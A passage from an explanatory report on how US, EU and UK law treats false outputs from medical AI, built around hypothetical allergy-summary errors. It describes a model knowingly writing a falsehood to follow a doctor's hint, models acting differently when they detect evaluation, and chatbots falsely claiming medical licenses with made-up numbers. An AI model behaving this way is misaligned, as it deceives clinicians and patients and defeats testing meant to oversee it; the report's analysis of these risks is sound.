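The first of these objections relies on a stricter standard than the FDA's. The agency asks for a plain-language account of the software's data, methods and testing, along with the relevant facts about the patient, and a doctor can review those without seeing any probabilities. The objection about citations is stronger, because a list of sources is little help to a doctor who has to look up every one to find the false one.

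The basis for the line "no known drug allergies" is the allergy field in the record. If the summarizer linked each line to its source, the doctor could catch the mistake in version B, where the model overlooked the allergy, and in version C, where it followed the doctor's hint. The FDA's guidance is most useful in version A, where the record was blank, because it recommends that the output alert the doctor to missing or corrupted data. An assistant that turns a blank field into "none" hides the missing data, which weakens its developer's argument that the software is exempt.

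Developers usually judge for themselves whether a product is exempt. They can ask the FDA for a determination, but they don't need its permission.

The FDA also considers automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and believes it is worse when a decision is urgent. Cooley complains that the agency still supports this concern with a single article from 2004. Better evidence now exists, including the trial in which errors planted in GPT-4o's advice lowered the scores of physicians trained to use AI.

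### Before a regulated product goes on sale

Suppose the allergy assistant were a regulated device because its developer marketed it for emergencies, when doctors have no time to open the chart. The developer would start with a risk analysis, normally following the international standard ISO 14971. The developer would identify how the assistant could hurt a patient, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, reduce the risks, and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

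A careful developer would consider causes at this point, because different causes need different remedies. Printing "not recorded" for a blank field prevents version A, but it doesn't stop a model from following a doctor's hint. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable still depends on the probability and severity of harm, so a fabrication and a knowing falsehood count the same if they are equally likely to lead to the same allergic reaction.

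On August 18, 2026, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The paper describes grading a function by how far it directs or takes action and by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. According to Innolitics, advice on treating poison ivy would rank low, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain would rank high. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking.

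Performance testing comes next. The FDA suggests choosing from ten kinds of benchmark test, depending on the product. Several would expose false outputs:

- Tests of calibration would count false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure.
- Tests of escalation would check whether the product reassures people when it should send them for urgent care. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count against it.
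- Tests of robustness would repeat and reword questions and change the order of the information.

In Innolitics' account, none of the ten covers whether a model represented its own answer as false. The robustness tests could still catch version B, but catching version C would require leading questions from a doctor. The proposed tests include emotional manipulation and adversarial prompts. A doctor who mentions that no allergy is expected is using neither, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

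The developer would set its scoring rules and pass marks in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Because benchmark scores may not predict performance in real care, the FDA also describes five ways to confirm them. These methods range from running the product on past patients' data to a prospective clinical study, which not every product would need. "Shadow deployment" falls between the two, with the product working on live cases but clinicians not seeing its output.

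Performance tests are useful only if the product behaves the same way in hospitals. Language models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, and may then behave differently. An assistant that defers to doctors less when it detects signs of a test could pass and then fail in hospitals, as in version C. Realistic methods such as shadow deployment therefore deserve more weight than benchmark scores.

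Developers would test the finished product rather than the underlying model, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This is sensible because the instructions and software around a model affect what it writes, but it also leaves developers vulnerable when another company updates the model. The FDA asks how developers could detect such updates, and suggests that model companies voluntarily file confidential technical information that device developers could cite.

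Innolitics strongly favors having the FDA accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It says this would save companies money and catch failures that no earlier study could predict. Innolitics advises companies seeking clearance, so it has an interest in the outcome. Monitoring would help with rare or new failures, but patients would bear the risk until someone noticed the failures. A false "no known drug allergies" looks ordinary, so reviewers would have to compare samples of the output with the underlying records.

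None of this is close to binding. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper has drawn more than 500 comments with competing advice.

It is unclear how many generative AI products the FDA has authorized. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that there were none among more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. Innolitics, however, points to UpDoc, which uses a language model to talk to patients and was cleared by the FDA in December 2025. They may both be right if they define generative products differently, because a fixed protocol rather than the language model makes UpDoc's clinical decisions.

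### After a patient is injured

Federal reporting rules apply once a regulated device is on the market. If the patient in the amoxicillin case survives a life-threatening reaction, the hospital has ten working days to report the injury to the developer. If the patient dies, the hospital must also tell the FDA. Doctors' offices don't have to make these reports.

The developer must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The deadline is five working days if the developer needs to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The false allergy line may therefore be reportable even if a doctor spots it in time.

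A malfunction is a device's failure to meet its specifications or perform as intended. Versions A, B and C all qualify, because the developer intended the assistant to summarize the record accurately. In version D, the vendor had tuned the product to suppress allergy warnings. Arguing that the software worked as designed wouldn't help the vendor much, because the specifications include the claims in the product's labeling, and the duty to report an injury covers harm from poor design.

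The developer must then investigate the event and evaluate its cause. This is the first time the rules require anyone to find out why a particular output was false. The investigators would need the record as the assistant received it, the doctor's instructions and the exact version of the software. They could run the case again with and without the doctor's hint. If the allergy appears only when the hint is removed, they have found a cause they can fix, even if they can't tell whether the model represented its sentence as false. If they don't look for the hint, they may fix something that didn't cause the error.

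An update that fixes the problem counts as a "correction" even if the product never leaves the hospital. The developer generally has ten working days to report a correction or removal that it makes to reduce a health risk. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how likely the product is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be. A recall over a false line about a patient's allergies could fall into the most serious class, whatever the investigators found. The FDA can also order a recall if the developer won't recall the product voluntarily and the danger is serious enough.

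These duties don't apply to exempt software. If a hospital discovers that an unregulated summarizer has written "no known drug allergies" for dozens of allergic patients, device law doesn't require the hospital or the developer to tell the FDA, though either can report voluntarily. For a regulated product, the reports and any recall could become useful evidence in a lawsuit, but the FDA doesn't compensate the patient.

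### What a report can say about the cause

Regulators in several countries describe device problems with a shared list of terms maintained by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. One set of terms describes what the user noticed, and others record what the investigation found and concluded. A reporter can choose a term for an incorrect or inadequate result, or for a software problem. An investigator can then attribute the problem to the device's design, for example, or conclude that the cause was not established.

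The standard terms for incident reports appear to include none for software that misstated information it held. A reporter can describe the misstatement in the form's free-text section, but someone searching the FDA's database by standard term would find the report mixed with those of miscalculations and display faults. This is one reason nobody can count knowing falsehoods in incident reports.

Regulators could partly address the problem by adding two terms, one for output that contradicts the source data and one for output that has no source. The first would cover versions B and C, and the second would cover version A. A hospital that kept the logs could usually tell which term applied. A separate term for knowing falsehood would be much harder to apply, since the logs alone would rarely show whether a falsehood was knowing.

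### Chatbots and mental health

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on November 6, 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices by then, but none for a mental health condition, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said at the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

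ArentFox Schiff describes the committee as evaluating whether such tools need premarket review. The committee only advises the FDA, which makes the decision. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has since listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as under construction. The agency has also admitted some generative products to a pilot program called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorization while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone with an AI voice.

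A chatbot's claim to be a therapist is false whether the model made it up or internally represented it as untrue. The FDA first considers what the company intends the product to do, so a general-purpose companion app may fall outside device law even if its characters offer therapy. For this reason, some patient groups want oversight to cover chatbots that aren't marketed for health.

### The European Union

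The Medical Device Regulation, one of two overlapping sets of EU rules, covers software that its developer intends for a medical purpose. It has no general exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs assessment by an outside body, and its classification gets stricter as the potential harm from a wrong decision increases. Software that only stores or retrieves records is not a device, so a summarizer can be a borderline case.

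The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Most medical AI qualifies as high-risk because it is a regulated device, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment. Xu instead traces the status to Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which does include emergency patient triage. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply in 2026 and 2027.

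| | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Risk management and clinical evidence | Data quality, event logging, human oversight and stated accuracy levels |
| After sale | Serious incidents reported within 15 days at most | Performance monitoring, with only breaches of fundamental rights reported separately for devices |
| When it applies | Since May 2021, with extra time until the end of 2028 for some older software | August 2, 2028 for devices and December 2, 2027 for the Annex III list |

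Under the Medical Device Regulation, the 15-day reporting limit shortens to ten days for a death and two for a serious public health threat. Developers must report incidents that led to serious harm or might have. They must then investigate, much as in the United States. The AI Act could make these investigations easier, because high-risk systems must log events automatically and hospitals will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The dates for these duties could move again for medical products. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed separate reforms that would remove most of these duties from the AI Act for devices and leave them to future device rules.

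Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether distorting decisions is the objective or the effect, but it fits fabrications and oversights poorly because of the word "purposefully". It would apply more plausibly to the vendor in version D if the vendor suppressed warnings to hide a fault.

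### The United Kingdom

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats general-purpose language models much as the FDA does. A model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but it probably is one if a company adapts it for a medical purpose.

AI scribes are more likely to count as medical devices in Britain than in the United States. NHS England's April 2025 *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* treats summarizing with generative AI as probably a device function and plain transcription as probably not one. The distinction makes sense, because a doctor who remembers the conversation can check a transcript more easily than they can notice what a summary left out.

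Software that counts as a medical device doesn't always get much scrutiny. British rules still put much of it in the lowest risk class, where companies declare their own compliance. Since June 2025, stricter monitoring rules in Great Britain have required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. The MHRA set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

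## Which legal claims depend on someone knowing that a statement was false?

Fraud claims require proof that somebody knew a statement was false, and some other claims are worth more with that proof. Malpractice claims, product claims and device recalls don't require it.

It matters whether a claim is about the model's output or the developer's statements about its product. For example, a model might write "no known drug allergies" about a patient, and its developer may have told hospitals that the assistant reports every allergy in the record. Somebody at the developer wrote or approved that promise, so a court can examine what that person knew. In the published cases closest to this subject, any dispute about knowledge was over what people knew, and it usually concerned a company's statements to its customers.

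### Innocent, negligent and fraudulent misrepresentation

American courts recognize three claims for false statements, which differ mainly in what the speaker had to know.

| Claim | The speaker's knowledge | What a successful claimant can get |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent misrepresentation | None needed | Usually cancellation of the contract |
| Negligent misrepresentation | None needed, if a careful speaker would have learned the truth | Compensation |
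| Fraudulent misrepresentation | Knew the statement was false, or knew there was no proper basis for it | Compensation and often punitive damages |

A claim for innocent misrepresentation mostly helps the hospital. If the vendor honestly but wrongly said that its assistant never fills in blank fields, the hospital could try to cancel the purchase, but the patient has no contract to cancel.

Negligent misrepresentation suits a patient's case better. Under the Second Restatement, a person who carelessly gives false information can be liable if someone relies on it and physically injures a third person who was foreseeably at risk. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). Several school districts had written glowing references for a former employee without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct, and a student at his next school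 alleged that he molested her. The court allowed her to sue the districts even though she had never seen the letters. A patient could similarly argue that a vendor's false assurances led the hospital to trust the assistant.

The Restatement defines fraud more broadly than lying. Speakers act fraudulently if they believe the statement is false, lack the confidence in it that they express, or know that they lack the basis they imply. A junior doctor who never opens the chart and writes "no known drug allergies" as a guess has scienter, the state of mind required for fraud. So does one who reads the penicillin entry and leaves it out, but not one who reads the chart and overlooks the entry. If doctors had written all the summaries, the gap-filling in version A and the knowing falsehood in version C would both meet the scienter requirement, while the oversight in version B would not.

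But no person made that guess in version A or had that knowledge in version C, so a fraud claim over the summary itself would depend on whether a court would attribute the guess or knowledge to a person or organization.

Version D doesn't raise that difficulty. If the people who suppressed the warnings also told the hospital that the assistant reported all recorded allergies, they knowingly made a false statement. The patient doesn't need to have heard it, because the Restatement allows a claim for physical injuries when a third person, here the doctor, relied on the false statement. If the vendor had clearly disclosed the suppression to the hospital, the fraud claim would be much weaker, although the patient could still sue over the design.

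The Theranos prosecutions show how much fraud liability depends on the individual defendant. The company's blood analyzers gave unreliable results. In 2022, one federal jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, while another convicted her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding both groups. Both trials involved the same analyzers, and neither required the jury to consider a machine's knowledge.

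### Deceptive claims about accuracy

Consumer protection laws often apply to false statements even without proof of intent. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. European law on unfair commercial practices is similar. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), the EU's highest court held that a travel company's false claim to have exclusive rights to certain hotels could be misleading even if the company had taken proper care.

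Knowledge can still increase what the claimant recovers. Under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, consumers normally recover their economic losses, but if the company acted knowingly, a jury can award up to three times those losses and add damages for mental anguish. But the statute mostly excludes claims for bodily injury, and businesses with assets of $25 million or more can't sue under it as consumers. The allergic patient and a large hospital would both recover little under it, so enforcement depends heavily on the state's attorney general.

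Texas used the statute in September 2024 to settle with Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI summarized patients' records and drafted clinical notes. At least four Texas hospitals had the software, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

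If reviewers find no severe errors in a random sample of summaries, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three divided by the sample size. Pieces would therefore have needed to check roughly 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. Physicians at the University of California, Davis, flagged potentially serious errors in about one in 20 of the scribe drafts they checked. That rate is about 5,000 times as high, though they were checking a different product and perhaps using a broader definition of a serious error.

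The attorney general alleged that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and "may have violated" the statute (quoted in Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. It agreed to disclose its accuracy metrics clearly and conspicuously (Holland & Knight, 2024).

Texas therefore never had to prove that anyone at Pieces knew the rates were wrong, and the settlement doesn't establish that anyone did. Proof that someone knew might have supported a fraud claim by the hospitals. Patients would still have needed to show that a false summary injured them.

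Other states have sued OpenAI under the same type of law. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) lists a suit by Florida in June 2026 and suits by at least six more states on October 14. No court had ruled on any of them by October 25.

### A chatbot that claimed a medical license

Pennsylvania's medical board has sued over a false statement that a chatbot made about itself. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account on Character.AI, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

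The investigator told the character that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess his need for medication, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have a degree from Imperial College London and to be registered in the UK. When asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which isn't valid for practicing medicine in the state.

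The license number looks fabricated. The claim to hold a license is harder to classify, because the model may have represented itself internally as software and still claimed to hold one to stay in character. The board doesn't need to settle this to pursue its allegation that Character Technologies practiced medicine unlawfully by letting a character hold itself out as a licensed doctor. Under the state's Medical Practice Act, it can seek an injunction without showing that anyone was injured. An injunction would stop the conduct but wouldn't compensate users.

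According to Dechert, Character Technologies argues that its characters are fictional and that prominent disclaimers accompany every chat. That would be a good answer to a fraud claim, which requires reliance, because a user who knows a conversation is fiction can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. The argument seems weaker against the board's claim, which concerns how the character presented itself, because the character said it was licensed when somebody directly asked.

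The behavior wasn't unique to Character.AI. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026) describes tests of ten popular chatbots for companionship and role-play, five of which gave a false Pennsylvania license number. A character on one of them, Replika, first recommended seeing a health care provider, but gave a number after the reporter told the character it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini didn't claim to be licensed in the same circumstances.

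The Pennsylvania case has no reported ruling. AI CERTs, a certification company, reported that a judge had scheduled an evidentiary hearing for May 28, but no account of its outcome appears to be public. Character Technologies then filed for bankruptcy on October 12. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but the pause doesn't apply to governments enforcing regulatory law, so the board can probably continue its case.

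The larger uncertainty is who will run the platform. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court what conditions they wanted in any sale, including the removal of characters that present themselves as doctors or therapists (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The draft sale contract filed in November contained none of these conditions (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). A court could still add some of them to the order approving the sale.

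A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition has since won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8. If characters still claim to be licensed after the new owner takes over, Pennsylvania may have to bring a new case.

### Laws on false credentials

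California has a specific law for the same problem. Assembly Bill 489, the newer of the two statutes that Winters cites, extends the state's existing rules on professional titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system. Neither the system's advertising nor its functions may use a term or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the licensing boards can enforce the ban.

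When a model falsely claims to be a clinician, a court doesn't need to ask what the model knew, because the developer already knows the claim is false. "I am a licensed psychiatrist" is false whenever software writes it about itself, whereas "No known drug allergies" is true of many patients, and a developer can't say in advance which summaries will get it wrong. The developer can search for false claims to be a clinician and block them before release, without seeing any patient's record. A court can reasonably expect the developer to do so whether the model invents the credential or represents it as false.

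A New York bill, which the state Senate passed in May 2026, would remove the disclaimer defense too, so operators could not escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. Dechert reports that the bill provides for penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Other states restrict AI therapy itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Such a ban can apply even to a chatbot that always discloses that it is software.

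### When the government pays for a false record

The False Claims Act is the main federal law against cheating government programs such as Medicare. It applies to anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for payment or causes someone else to submit one. Under the Act, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth, and reckless disregard for it. The government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed, so a company can't rely on an innocent interpretation that it thought of later.

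An AI scribe could easily cause a false claim. Medicare pays private insurance plans more for patients with certain serious diagnoses. If a scribe wrongly writes that a patient has diabetes, as happened in one draft in the California study, a doctor may sign the note and a plan may collect extra money for that diagnosis.

If nobody knew or should have suspected the error, the plan generally has to repay only the extra amount. If someone did know, the government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim, currently at least about $14,000. A whistleblower who brings the case usually gets 15% to 30% of the recovery. The patient gets nothing, even if the false diagnosis later leads to the wrong treatment.

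After being paid, a provider may also learn that a claim was false. It generally has to return a Medicare overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, with extra time for a good-faith investigation. A hospital that discovers its scribe has been adding diagnoses can't keep the overpayment, even if the original notes were innocent mistakes. A hospital that suspects this and cancels an audit to avoid confirming it risks a finding of deliberate ignorance.

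### Practice Fusion's prescribing alerts

The Practice Fusion case is the closest real counterpart to version D. Practice Fusion supplied doctors with electronic records software and supported itself through drug advertising, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2020). In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations.

Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked an opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain treatment. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the manufacturer's marketing department financed the payment and helped design the alert. Doctors saw only the alert in a patient's record, but both companies believed it would influence them to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and Practice Fusion promoted it to the manufacturer as a good return on investment.

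Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with soliciting a kickback and conspiring to do so. The company avoided a trial through a deferred prosecution agreement that required it to pay about $26 million in fines and forfeiture, publish documents about its conduct, and have an independent organization approve any future sponsored alerts. It paid another $118.6 million to settle civil claims, including some about 13 other sponsored alerts. Those claims were only allegations, except for the conduct it admitted in the criminal case.

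The kickback charges depended on people knowingly selling influence over doctors. They didn't require the alerts to be false, although the Department of Justice said that some departed from accepted medical standards. If the vendor in version D had suppressed allergy warnings because a penicillin maker paid it to, prosecutors could bring a similar case without proving that a particular summary was wrong.

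In the civil case, the government also alleged that Practice Fusion falsely told a certifying body that its records software could export a standard set of patient summaries. A federal program paid doctors to use certified software. Doctors then wrongly confirmed that they met the program's requirements, allegedly because the vendor had misled them. The government could pursue the vendor because the Act covers those who knowingly cause someone else's false claim. A doctor who innocently signs an inaccurate AI-generated note could be in the same position if the developer knowingly caused the error.

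Another health records company, eClinicalWorks, settled similar allegations for $155 million in 2017. The government alleged that the company had programmed in only the drug codes it needed to pass the certification test. Again, the people alleged to have known of the falsehood were those who prepared the software for testing.

All the money in the Practice Fusion settlement went to governments. A patient who became addicted after an alert would have had to sue separately for compensation, and the company's admissions could have been valuable evidence in that lawsuit.

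### Punitive damages and insurance

Proof of knowledge matters most directly to an injured patient when it supports punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. To get them in California, a patient has to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so a patient can prove it without showing that the vendor meant to hurt anyone.

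To award punitive damages against a corporation, California also requires the involvement of an officer, director or managing agent (someone with real authority over company policy). If a junior engineer in version D secretly suppressed the warnings, the patient could probably still get compensation but might not get punitive damages. The patient's claim for punitive damages would be much stronger if an executive had seen and approved the plan.

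Punitive damages could multiply the award, although the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution.

Proving that a defendant knew a statement was false can make it harder for the patient to collect. Liability insurance typically excludes injuries that the policyholder expected or intended, and professional policies often exclude fraud. California law bars insurers from covering willful acts or paying punitive damages. Insurers can still cover negligence and, usually, recklessness. A patient suing a small vendor may therefore collect more from a negligence verdict that an insurer will pay than from a fraud verdict that bankrupts the vendor.

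In version D, the insurer might argue that suppressing warnings across thousands of patients made it practically certain that someone would be injured. The vendor would reply that it never expected this patient to be injured. The outcome would depend on the policy's wording and what the vendor's staff had written to each other about the risk. The hospital would probably keep its own coverage if it didn't know about the suppression.

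A defendant can lack insurance coverage even if no one knew a statement was false, because some insurers have begun to offer policies that exclude injuries from generative AI. ArentFox Schiff advises health care organizations to confirm that their policies cover AI product-liability claims.

### How a developer comes to know

Fabrication is foreseeable in general, and testing can give a developer knowledge of a specific failure. Suppose a developer tests its assistant on 1,000 records with blank allergy fields, and the assistant writes "no known drug allergies" in 40 of them. At that rate, a hospital network with 50,000 such records should expect about 2,000 unsupported lines. If one in ten of those patients has a drug allergy, about 200 of the lines will be false and dangerous fabrications, though nobody will know which ones.

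The test changes the developer's position the next time the developer describes the product. A salesperson who said before the test that the assistant never invents allergy information may have been honestly mistaken, but an executive who has read the results and lets sales staff repeat the claim is making a knowing misrepresentation.

Fraud is harder to establish when a developer stays silent, because a company generally has no duty to disclose everything it knows. But a developer that advertises its product's accuracy while leaving out a serious known failure may be telling a half-truth, which can count as fraud. Many states also require manufacturers to warn about dangers they discover after a sale. A developer that knew about the 40 unsupported lines and told no hospital could face a failure-to-warn claim and, if senior staff knew how serious the danger was, punitive damages.

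T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson argue in *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) that algorithms can't form the required intent, so courts hearing defamation cases over false AI statements may ask whether the company was reckless in designing or deploying the model. They think courts will probably treat a company's failure to act after notice as evidence of reckless disregard. These are predictions, since most such cases have ended without a substantive ruling.

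A securities case shows how a company's own records can be evidence of what it knew. In 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it had to tell regulators what had happened. Investors sued. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, report that a federal judge compared the two accounts and found the gaps sufficient for the investors to plead both falsity and scienter, though they still had to prove their case.

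The judge also found that calling the cars "fully driverless" was too vague to support a legal claim, but that "Level 4 autonomy" has a technical definition the court could use as a benchmark. Similarly, a vendor that calls its summaries "highly accurate" takes less legal risk than one that advertises a severe hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000.

Pao and colleagues expect new AI laws to create more records of this kind. New York's RAISE Act, for example, will require large developers to give regulators confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Those summaries will rarely cover errors like a false allergy line, so the more useful evidence for medical software will usually be test results, complaints from hospitals and, if the product is a regulated device, malfunction reports to the FDA. A report of even one false allergy line establishes a date after which the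 developer can't claim to have been unaware of the problem.

A knowledge requirement gives developers a reason not to look for false outputs. The False Claims Act partly counters this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as does negligence law by holding companies responsible for what reasonable testing would have found. Publishing bad results also has a legal advantage, because it is hard to accuse a developer of hiding a failure it told hospitals about.

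Notice has to concern the failure that caused the injury. Winters, for instance, argues that OpenAI's system card put the company on notice before his embolism, but the risks OpenAI acknowledged in the card were emotional overreliance and users treating the model as human. A developer that has tested its assistant only on blank allergy fields has notice of version A. It could still try to argue that it didn't know the assistant would follow a doctor's hint, as in version C.

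## Whose knowledge counts when no person knew?

Suppose a clerk had summarized the patient's record in version C of the allergy case. The clerk saw the penicillin entry, remembered that the doctor expected no allergies, and wrote "no known drug allergies" to avoid an argument. The law would generally treat the hospital as knowing what the clerk knew, even if nobody else there had heard of the patient. Now suppose an AI assistant wrote the same line for the same reason. The model registered the allergy, but a model can't be an employee, and no person knew the line was false.

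This gap matters mainly for claims that require scienter. Courts have several ways of deciding what a company knew, and scholars have proposed others for AI.

### What one employee knew

*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* traces the basic American rule to a 1909 Supreme Court decision, which let courts charge corporations with the "knowledge and purposes of their agents". The rule applies only if the employee was doing their job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) explains that prosecutors in a criminal case must prove that at least one employee had the required state of mind. English criminal law was traditionally narrower and counted only the state of mind of people senior enough to be the company's "directing mind", which would exclude a clerk.

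This rule covers version D, where people at the vendor knew they had suppressed the warnings, but not version C. The Third Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the model has no knowledge that a court could attribute to the hospital or the developer.

### Adding up what several people knew

In the 1980s, a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once. Federal law required the bank to report these withdrawals. It didn't, and a jury convicted it of 31 felonies.

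In *United States v. Bank of New England*, the trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew at work. If one employee knew part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this let the jury convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court replied in 1987, according to the opinion on OpenJurist, that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and can't claim innocence on the ground that no single person knew everything.

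This is the collective-knowledge doctrine, but the jury also had to find that the bank had acted willfully, either through an employee or through "flagrant organizational indifference". There was evidence that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because the man was "a good customer". Nyquist and colleagues therefore think the conviction rested on her state of mind. That may go slightly too far, since the court also thought the jury could have found flagrant indifference in the staff's failure to ask questions.

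Later courts have mostly refused to find a guilty state of mind by adding together what different innocent employees knew. In a 2010 False Claims Act case against Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a federal appeals court held that collective knowledge was an inappropriate basis for proving scienter. Another appeals court had rejected a similar argument in a 2003 case against Westinghouse. When prosecutors charged the utility Pacific Gas and Electric with willful safety violations, the judge let the indictment stand but told the trial jury that to convict, it had to find that an individual employee had acted willfully.

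The Department of Justice has been moving in the same direction. In December 2025, the head of its Criminal Division said it didn't want to hold companies liable for diffuse knowledge, though he allowed for exceptions. Nyquist and colleagues, whose law firm defends companies, welcome this but warn that courts dislike companies that deliberately keep employees apart so that nobody learns too much.

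In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis raises a different objection, that the law uses one doctrine for every corporation although what it means for a corporation to know something varies with its size and industry. For example, if a nurse at a two-doctor clinic knows about an allergy, the patient's doctor can be expected to hear of it, but in a network of 40 hospitals, what a nurse at one knows may never reach the other hospitals.

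The doctrine could apply to version C without any evidence about the model. Suppose a nurse at the same hospital recorded the allergy two years ago but never saw the summary, while the doctor saw the summary but didn't know about the allergy. Together, they knew enough to show that the line was false. But the same is true of version B, where the assistant overlooked the entry, so the doctrine would not distinguish an oversight from a knowing falsehood. A court that followed the SAIC decision would refuse to combine what the nurse and the doctor knew in either version. The doctrine is even harder to apply to the developer, because none of its employees knew about the allergy or saw the summary.

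### What the programmer knew

A Singapore case about cryptocurrency is closer to this problem, because software made the disputed decisions on both sides. The trading company B2C2 used a program that set its own prices on an exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine left the program without normal market data, and it sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

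Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 should not profit from it. Under Singapore law, such a mistake can undo a contract if the other party knew about it, or in some circumstances should have known. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) looked at what the programmer knew. Both trading programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the court could trace a trade back to the person who had written the rule. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. The court also counted anything he learned between writing the program and the moment of the contract.

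Commentators had objected that if the court looked only at what the traders knew at the time of the trade, anyone who used an algorithm would be immune, and that if it looked at the programmer, it would be expecting him to foresee a future mistake. The court replied that the programmer needed to have only a type of mistake in mind, not the specific one that occurred.

Quoine lost to B2C2, whose programmer, according to Asia Law Network, had no actual knowledge of the mistake. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports a four-judge majority. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have realized on learning of the trades.

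The decision is about contracts and doesn't bind American or European courts. Its reasoning also fits version D better than version C, because in version D the vendor's engineers made a deliberate change that produced the false line. In version C, nobody wrote a rule telling the model to favor a doctor's hint over the chart. The model learned to defer during training, and the same request may produce a different answer the next time.

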